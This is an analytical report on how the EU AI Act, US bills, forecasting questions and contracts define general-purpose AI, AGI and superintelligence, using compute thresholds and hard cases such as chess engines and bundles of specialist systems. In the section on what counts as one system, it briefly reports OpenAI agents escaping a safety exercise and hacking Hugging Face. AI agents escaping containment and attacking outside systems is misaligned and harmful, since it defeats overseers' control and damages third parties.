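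## How current laws separate general models from narrow ones

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

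This definition requires competence at many tasks but not excellence at any, so a mediocre chatbot can meet it while the best chess engine cannot. It doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, which tasks count as distinct, or what level of performance is competent.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if

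- its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations), and
- it can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The Commission decided that a precise list of abilities and tasks was not feasible because models and their uses vary so much. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It also included language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

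The figure of 10^23 comes from a passage in the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a large amount of training data should count as general. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The six consists of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to adjust the model afterwards. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after 1.7 trillion.

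The consultation draft had proposed a limit ten times lower, 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it because the draft's examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. It considered these examples unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The change was therefore based on who develops small models, not on how broad those models are.

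The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the new level and another 126 that might have reached it. The status of more than a third of these models was therefore uncertain to outsiders, even though the rule uses one easily stated number.

### The chess player and the transcriber

The guidelines apply the test to ten hypothetical models:

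| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can do few tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No | No |
| Model of weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Speech generator that reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
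| Image upscaler | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Image repairer | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music generator with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sound-effects generator | 10^24 | Yes | No |

The chess-playing model has ten times the required compute but fails the second condition, because it produces moves rather than language, images or video. The guidelines then apply the definition, which confirms that the model is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or video games.

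The transcriber meets both conditions of the test, since its output is text. The Commission still excludes it if transcribing speech is all it can do competently, because the definition takes priority over the test.

Six of the nine models outside the category meet the test. This is not an error rate, because the Commission picked the examples to explain its rule. The examples do show that the second condition removes narrow systems only when their output is something other than language or pictures. The guidelines treat the image upscaler as meeting the test, even though the test refers to generating images from text and an upscaler starts from another image.

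A chess program could also meet the test by giving its moves as text, such as "Nf3", as some language models trained on written records of chess games already do. With 10^24 FLOP of training, such a model would arguably meet both conditions, though it would be no broader than AlphaZero's chess network. QUEEN, which explains its moves in English, would be harder to classify because the language model inside it may be able to discuss other subjects. In both cases, a regulator would have to look at what the system can do.

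### Exceptions in both directions

Unlike the exception that removes the transcriber, a second exception adds models that do not meet the test. It classifies such a model as general-purpose if it exceptionally displays significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. This could apply to an efficient language model trained with slightly less than 10^23 FLOP, or to a robot controller that can do hundreds of household jobs but produces only movements.

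The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the test is "not an absolute rule" and that each case needs its own assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) is therefore misleading when it says that training compute "shall be used" instead of a list of functions. Compute is only the starting point, because a model that meets the compute criterion can still be excluded if it is narrow, and one that does not meet it can still be included if it is broad.

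Neither exception sets a test score that a model must meet to qualify. The Commission may use benchmarks in future, and the studies for its Joint Research Centre propose ways to score a model across several domains. For now, a developer that claims its model is narrow would presumably describe the training data and show that the model fails at tasks outside its specialty.

A company whose narrow model meets the test has good reason to point out that the model is narrow, but a company whose broad model falls below the threshold gains nothing by announcing that it is broad. The regulator is therefore more likely to learn of false triggers than of misses.

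The low threshold is still defensible because the basic duties are fairly light. Suppliers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and some open-source suppliers are exempt from part of this. Under the formula for setting thresholds, a low probability that a model is general is enough to justify applying these duties, because mistakenly applying them to a narrow model does little harm.

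If a supplier trains its own general model further to make a chess specialist, the guidelines treat the result as a later stage of the same model, not as a new, narrow one. If another company modifies the model, it normally becomes a supplier of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For an original trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^24 FLOP, ten times the amount in the basic test.

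### The higher threshold for systemic risk

The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", including evaluations, incident reports and protection against cyberattacks. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

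Under the Act, the higher threshold for advanced models applies only to those that are general-purpose, which excludes game programs. It would not apply to a chess engine trained with 10^26 FLOP, however well the engine played.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company should estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can try to rebut the presumption with actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's size, data and training. The company bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

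A company cannot have its model removed from the category by showing that it has added safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model poses none. If the company succeeds on other grounds, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The supplier can ask for a reassessment after six months. The power to designate protects against missed models better than the exception for models below 10^23 does, because someone other than the supplier is responsible for looking for them.

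### The 2026 amendments

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists 11 changes, including later deadlines for high-risk systems and two new bans. None of them changes the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10^25 presumption. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update also gives 10^23 as the current figure in the guidelines.

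According to the European Union's amending *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office should exclusively supervise AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both, with some exceptions. The earlier rule applied only when the same company developed both. Whether a model is classified as general can therefore determine which authority supervises the products built on it, as well as which duties apply to the model.

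### What a compute-only rule would do to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero shows why the Commission needed a criterion besides training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A rule with only the 10^23 threshold would have classified it as a general model, although it could only play Go.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, makes the problem especially clear. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives

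6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took almost the same amount of compute as training AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 could do a wide range of tasks, including translating, answering questions, summarizing articles and writing simple programs, though often badly. No compute threshold could reliably separate the two models. The Commission's second condition does, because only GPT-3 generates language.

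A rough calculation shows where AlphaGo Zero's compute went. Epoch AI's figure fits the larger version of the program, which Silver and colleagues trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. A game lasts roughly 200 moves, the search explored 1,600 lines per move, and each line needed one pass through the network, at about 3.4 × 10^10 operations. Multiplying these gives

(2.9 × 10^7) × 200 × 1,600 × (3.4 × 10^10) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23.

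Nearly all of this computation went into self-play, which generated the training data. Adjusting the network took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.2% of the total. AlphaGo Zero therefore exceeds 10^23 FLOP only if self-play counts as training compute. A legal threshold needs to define what counts, and the Commission's guidelines include an annex on what to include and how to estimate it.

By the same arithmetic, the smaller version, which trained for three days, used about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the threshold, although this version was already superhuman. A compute-only rule would have classified the larger Go program as general and the smaller one as narrow, even though both used the same method and could do the same range of tasks.

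### American laws

The main American rules use a much higher figure, 10^26, but differ in whether they also require generality.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Must the model be general? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Yes | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Yes | Company can rebut; Commission can designate |
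| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10^26 operations | Not in the interim reporting rule | Lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Yes | Extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Above 10^26 operations | No | Compute cost above $100 million; separate rule for distilled models |

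President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, applicable in a wide range of contexts, and capable of posing serious risks to security or public health. But until the government set detailed criteria, the requirement applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this interim rule would have covered a chess engine trained with that much compute, even if it was neither general nor dangerous.

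SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, closes this gap. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be

1. trained on a broad data set,
2. designed for generality of output, and
3. adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

AlphaZero would fail all three conditions. The first two depend on how the developer built the model, so documents about its data and design could settle many cases without a benchmark. This makes them easier to check than the EU's "significant generality". They may also leave a gap, because if a model designed for one purpose turned out to have much wider abilities, its developer could argue that it never designed the model for generality. California's third condition, like the EU's test, sets no minimum number of tasks.

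New York's legislature passed a simpler definition in June 2025. The original RAISE Act applied to any "artificial intelligence model" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered a model made from one of these by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, if that cost more than $5 million. The definition did not require a model to be general, so it would have covered a chess engine that exceeded the compute and cost thresholds. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the bill in December 2025 brought the law closer to California's.

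Whether a law mentions generality hardly matters for game programs at present, because known ones fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. AlphaGo Zero used about one three-hundredth of that amount, and few organizations would have a reason to spend enough to reach the threshold for a better Go player. If someone found a profitable use for an extremely large specialist model, such as one for weather or financial markets, the threshold would no longer be enough to exclude narrow models.

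### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and outsiders can in principle check a developer's figure against records of hardware use. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Like Bommasani and colleagues, Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter, and they would base decisions about safeguards mainly on closer assessments of capability.

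Sara Hooker is more critical of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because smaller models often outperform much larger ones. According to *Beyond Training*, she also objects that the thresholds don't account for inference.

Hooker's objections are very strong against a rule that relies on compute alone, but weaker against the EU's approach, in which other evidence can override the compute figure. Even so, a first filter has to miss few of the models that matter, and rising efficiency makes this harder each year.

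Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, the requirement after t months would be

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8).

An ability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 after about 27 months. This estimate is uncertain. If the compute required halves every 5 to 14 months, the tenfold drop would take from about a year and a half to almost four years. Even at the slowest rate, a threshold could become badly out of date before a legislature changed it.

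Models have already fallen below both EU figures in this way. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from it, roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the most advanced models available, on several mathematics and programming tests. The Commission would have had to use its designation power to apply the Act's systemic-risk rules to R1.

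The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has a similar problem. Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model that Microsoft released in 2024, was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. This took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a quarter of GPT-3's figure. Yet Phi-3-mini scored about 69% on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, compared with 44% for GPT-3. It is a strong candidate for the exception that brings broad models below the threshold into the category. However, other models wrote part of its training text, and the estimate leaves out the compute they used, so the total may be much higher.

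Developers can also use these methods deliberately. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to stay below a threshold, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute than usual when people use the model. A rule can address the first three by adding up the compute from every stage. SB 53 does some of this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

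Adding up training stages does not address the fourth method, in which a model writes a longer chain of reasoning or tries a problem many times and picks the best answer. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model does much more work per answer. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and would be hard to achieve on tasks where nobody can tell which attempt is right.

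The extra work must be repeated each time someone uses the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, generating a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations, so a 100,000-token chain of reasoning takes about 2 × 10^16. Five billion answers of that length would use 10^26 operations. This limits how widely a company can offer the improved performance but hardly restrains someone who needs only a few very good answers.

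A fixed threshold can also produce more false triggers over time. When ordinary developers can afford 10^25 FLOP, many models above the threshold will no longer match the most advanced ones, while efficient models below it may match them. The EU Act accounts for this by letting the Commission change the figure and add other indicators. The guidelines also state that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, so a company can argue that better models have overtaken its own.

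The requirement of generality matters more when a threshold is lowered to catch efficient models. At the 10^22 figure in the Commission's draft, even the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero would have had enough compute, and only its inability to produce language or pictures would have excluded it. The American threshold is so high that the wording on generality seems almost unnecessary for now, but that wording would matter a great deal if a legislature lowered the number.

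## Definitions of AGI and superintelligence as thresholds

The main AI laws do not use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence", but forecasting questions, contracts and proposed laws use them as thresholds. Their definitions can therefore have large consequences. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as a person, and superintelligence means AI that does nearly all of them much better.

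Three hard cases help test these definitions. A chess engine is superhuman but narrow. A set of narrow systems behind one interface, such as a chat window that sends each request to one of them, can look general although none of them is. A language model that calls a chess engine to choose its moves is broad, but its best skill comes from another program.

### A forecasting question with four tests

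Users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, have been predicting the arrival of "weakly general AI" since the site published Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The author is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the site. To qualify, one system has to

1. pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges exchange typed messages with a person and a program and try to tell which is which,
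2. score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret,
3. reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and
4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

Early Atari agents failed at Montezuma's Revenge because the player has to do many things right before scoring any points. Agent57 eventually passed the human score, but the 100-hour limit is much harder to meet. That limit allows about 21.6 million frames, and Agent57 needed 3,600 times as many to pass the human score in Skiing. The third and fourth tests, like Chollet's formula, limit how much practice a system can have.

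A chess engine would fail all four tests. A bundle of specialist systems, one for each test, might pass them, so the question also requires a unified system. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while it plays the game. The stated purpose of this requirement is to exclude a set of subsystems cobbled together for these particular tasks.

The clause has to rely on this purpose because a bundle of separate programs could satisfy its examples. A chat program could read the game player's log and describe its progress fluently without taking part in the play. According to a copy of the question from Our World in Data (2023), the question's author and two AI experts of his choice would settle such disputes by majority vote.

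The unity clause also allows a developer to train a single network specifically for all four tests. The developer could give a large language model extra training on Winograd schemas, school mathematics and Montezuma's Revenge. The resulting network would have one set of weights and could explain itself, yet it might be no better at anything else. The question limits the number of SAT exams in the training data but allows any amount of other mathematics, so the network's success would be weak evidence that it was more general than the original model.

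Chess is not one of the tests, so a borrowed chess engine would make no difference. The equivalent here is a language model that calls a ready-made Montezuma's Revenge player, which the clause seems to rule out. It is less clear what the judges should do if the language model wrote and trained that player itself within the 100 hours. The player would be a specialized subsystem, but building one for an unfamiliar game is the kind of ability the question is meant to test, so the judges should probably accept it.

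Between 30 October 2025 and 26 July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI moved ten months later, from 17 October 2027 to 23 August 2028. Over the same period, the median for a more demanding question on "general AI", whose tests include assembling a model car, moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. General pessimism about AI would not explain these opposite shifts. One possible reason is that the easier question needs somebody to run an odd set of tests on one system, and a threshold can be recorded as missed simply because nobody runs the test. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019, and few companies have much to gain from a record at Montezuma's Revenge.

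### A score over ten domains

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten domains, taken from a theory of human intelligence known as Cattell-Horn-Carroll, and adapt tests that psychologists give to people. Each domain is worth up to 10 points:

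AGI score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀, with each x between 0 and 10.

A score of 100 counts as AGI. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a dropped bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
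| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list and add to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid false facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
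| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system can earn at most 10 points in any one domain, and skills within a domain have lower caps. Arithmetic is worth 2 points, plus 1 for speed, so a calculating program could earn at most 3 however much it improved. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so its score would not rise even if it became the best mathematician in the world. The score therefore rewards breadth in the same way as the capped Atari scores. A chess engine would score zero because the questions do not cover chess and the engine cannot read them.

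*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists specified the ten domains in advance, so developers cannot qualify a system by choosing only the tests on which it excels. The paper also notes that the definition does not state whether a system can qualify by responding to prompts or must act on its own.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that, at total scores below 100, a strong domain can make up for a missing one. In an example from Reynolds's *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this criticism. They describe a system with 90 points and no long-term memory as having a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

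The objection does not affect Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, because a system can reach 100 only by getting full marks in every domain. It would affect any law that set a lower threshold. At a threshold of 50, a bundle of five perfect specialist systems would qualify despite scoring zero in half the domains. But requiring 100 would probably miss some systems that most people would call general. Hendrycks and colleagues say that full marks represent a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, which is more than a college degree implies. A system only as capable as an ordinary graduate would therefore fall short.

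A bundle of ten perfect specialists is harder to classify. The specialists would have to work together closely, because some of the tests need several abilities at once. Following a film, for example, requires processing pictures and sound and remembering the plot. Hendrycks and colleagues also distrust workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", such as a search tool that makes up for unreliable recall or a very long prompt that stands in for lasting memory. But they would accept a separate memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. They apparently object to a separate part only when it hides a missing ability.

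### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology. An unusual clause would have ended some of those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a disagreement about AGI could have been very expensive for a company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording over seven years.

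OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition excludes a chess engine, but because it refers to "systems" in the plural, a large enough collection of narrow systems could arguably qualify. The charter did not list the work or provide a way to measure performance, so two companies with opposite interests were unlikely to agree on when the definition had been met.

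In December 2024, The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is much easier to measure than generality, but it is a very poor proxy for it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that a financial definition would make Aladdin, BlackRock's trading software, more general than any language model.

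The reported test covered only OpenAI's own systems, so another company's software could not have triggered it. It works poorly as a definition of AGI because it could have counted a very successful narrow product from OpenAI and missed a broadly capable model if competition had kept that model's profits low. It may still have suited the contract, which was partly meant to ensure that investors got their return before Microsoft lost its rights.

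OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the companies had changed the procedure, and that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. A panel reduces the risk that OpenAI declares AGI out of self-interest, but neither company published the criteria, so outsiders could not tell how the panel would treat a bundle.

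The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Verge reaches the same conclusion. Fixed dates and a cap on the payments have replaced a threshold that the two companies had redefined at least twice.

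### Bills, statements and a draft treaty

Proposals to restrict superintelligence need a definition that people can apply before the system exists. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. To count as artificial superintelligence under the bill, an AI must have, or be easy to modify so that it has, all of the following:

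- the ability to let software operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments,
- the ability to let software match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and
- the potential to let software change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

The second condition excludes narrow systems such as chess engines. But the bill's duties do not depend on this definition. The developer of any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit it to a federal testing programme before releasing it or pay at least $1 million a day. That would include a chess engine, even though it could never count as superintelligence. The programme would use the definition only to decide what to look out for. Its vagueness is therefore less harmful, since a mistake in applying it would lead to bad advice to Congress rather than a fine. MIRI's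 *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the bill and finds only small problems with it.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. The summary in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as an AI system that either matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

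The first alternative drops the Senate bill's requirements of autonomy and self-modification and replaces "most" domains with "a broad range". A chess engine would still be exempt, but a court could easily find that current language models qualify, since they match ordinary people at writing, translation, programming and many other tasks. This would be a serious false trigger if the sponsors mean to ban only systems far more capable than today's. A ban needs a higher threshold than a testing requirement, so the wording in the summary should not be easier to meet than the Senate bill's.

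The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, uses a much higher standard. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and calls for a prohibition on it until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. This definition clearly exempts game programs and every language model that loses to grandmasters and to the best people in many other fields. But it gives regulators little help in deciding when to act, because they can only be certain that a system meets the definition after developers have built it.

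Aguirre, who wrote the Metaculus question, offers a more practical rule in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He defines AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and applies the term only to systems that are all of highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He would regulate systems more strictly the more of these properties they have. AlphaZero plays its games very well but has little generality, so it would face light rules. A self-driving car combines autonomy with skill at one job.

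Aguirre's rule handles the bundle well, which has wide coverage but little autonomy if it only forwards requests. But a language model can change category without any new training. It may have little autonomy when it answers one question at a time, but gain a great deal when someone puts it in a harness that lets it plan, use a computer and work for days. Regulators who apply the rule therefore have to decide whether the harness is part of the system.

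A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 mostly avoids having to recognize superintelligence. It defines the term as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but its main limits apply to compute. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, with possible exceptions for fields such as medicine. AlphaGo Zero, at about 3.4 × 10^23, would have needed monitoring. A Go program trained with three times as much compute would have been illegal without an exception. MIRI presumably accepts restricting some harmless systems because it considers missing even one dangerous system catastrophic.

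### The White House's "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The accord is one page long and applies to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text, but the quoted passages don't define super intelligence or set a level of ability at which the commitments begin.

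Trump also signed an executive order that day. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the order applies only to the executive branch and leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to consider.

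In official correspondence, a chess engine now counts as super intelligence because the new term covers everything the old one did. This is harmless in a press release, but it could cause confusion if Congress later passed a ban or imposed a duty using the term without defining it. One reader might apply it to every AI program, and another only to systems far beyond human ability.

The table shows how each definition treats the three cases. The last column shows whether the chess engine's skill brings the language model closer to the threshold.

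| Definition | Covers a chess engine? | Covers a bundle? | Does a borrowed chess engine count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | No | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Unclear | No |
| Reported profit test | If profitable enough | If profitable enough | If it adds profit |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, superintelligence | No | Unclear | As one task among many |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, testing duty | Above 10^26 operations | Unclear | Only if its training compute counts |
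| Sanders–Casar, first alternative | No | Probably | As one task among many |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Unclear | As one task among many |
| Aguirre | No | Not without autonomy | Slightly |
| MIRI's draft treaty, training limit | Above 10^24 FLOP | Unclear | Only if its training compute counts |
| White House order | Yes | Yes | Already covered |

Every definition that refers to breadth exempts the chess engine. The only ones that don't refer to breadth are the tests based on profit or compute and the order that only changes a name. Half of the definitions leave it unclear whether the bundle of systems qualifies, mainly because they don't specify what counts as one system.

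### What counts as one system

An AI product can contain a language model, a harness, a search tool, several specialist programs and many copies of the same model working together. Evaluators can test the model alone or the whole product, and the results may differ greatly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whether a company has to submit a product for testing can depend on whether the product counts as one AI system or several. The bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". Suppose a company trains 20 specialist models with 10^25 operations each and offers them through one interface. If each model is a separate system, all 20 are below the bill's threshold of 10^26. If the whole product is one program, its total is 2 × 10^26 and the company has to submit it for testing.

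The bill's definition of superintelligence seems to favour assessing a model together with its harness. The definition depends on what the AI can "enable a device or software" to do, and it includes AI that someone could easily modify to meet the conditions. A model that becomes autonomous as soon as a user adds an ordinary harness would therefore meet the first condition even before the harness is added.

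The European Commission has faced a similar question about high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines treat several linked AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Otherwise, a company could use one program to read job applications, another to score them and a third to rank the scores, then claim that none of them chose whom to hire. The guidelines extend this to groups of AI agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose. They concern a system's purpose rather than its generality.

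One good reason to count the assembled system is to prevent evasion. Another is that people use the whole system and are harmed by it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. More than a thousand agents took part in the escape, by Axios' account, and they coordinated with one another, so testing a single agent could easily have underestimated the danger.

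There is also no clear boundary between one system and several. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that any ability a computer has is, in principle, composed of a very large number of specialized operations. They therefore judge generality by how many tasks users can ask a system to do. By this standard, a bundle of services is general if it offers enough of them, whatever its internal design.

But counting every assembly of programs as a single system makes the threshold too easy to reach. A smartphone can play superhuman chess, translate, do arithmetic, recognize songs and plan a route, yet few people would call it an AGI. A language model with internet access can use almost any program online. If those programs' abilities counted as the model's own, a mediocre chatbot would become superhuman at chess once a user gave it a link to Stockfish.

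Access to specialist tools such as chess engines matters most for definitions that require superhuman performance. A chess engine doesn't raise a model's score if the score is capped at the level of an educated adult, because the best language models already play chess better than most adults. Under a definition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, each specialist tool lets the model beat the best people at a task they would otherwise still win. A model with enough of these tools could approach the threshold without getting better at learning or reasoning.

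Counting the model alone is also more practical. Its developer trains it once and can document it, while thousands of other companies may build it into products that the developer never sees. A regulator could not classify every combination of model and tools, and a model's legal status would change whenever someone released a new tool. Duties that apply before or during training have to refer to the model, because the products do not exist yet.

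Different kinds of duty can apply to different units. A rule about training can apply to the model, provided that evaluators test it with the tools and harness its users are likely to have. A rule about releasing a product can apply to the assembly. Forecasting questions can list the permitted tools in advance, which the Metaculus question does not do.

Evaluators could also judge whether an assembly is broad by testing its parts separately. Suppose a language model with a chess engine passes 100 varied tests. The model alone might pass 99 of them, and the engine alone might pass one. A bundle of 100 specialists could get the same score with no part passing more than one test. The method would underrate a system whose parts are capable only in combination, like those of a human brain.

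New tasks that combine several abilities avoid this unfairness because they test the system as a whole. The 300 or so work activities in the O*NET database can form about 45,000 pairs, far more than a company could prepare for one at a time. A bundle of specialist systems, one for each activity, would probably fail many of these combinations, because no part of it could work out how to divide an unfamiliar job and put the results together. If the bundle did succeed, it would have general capability however it was built.

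## Dangerous narrow systems and rules with more than one trigger

Excluding a chess engine from a definition of AGI is harmless, but a rule that applies only to general systems also exempts dangerous narrow systems. AI models for biology are the clearest example.

### Biological design models

Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, defines biological tools as AI systems that learn from biological data, such as genetic sequences, and support research and engineering, and describes how varied they are. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biological design models propose something new, such as a protein that will bind to a given target. Many of them use the same type of neural network as a chatbot but learn from sequences of amino acids or DNA instead of words.

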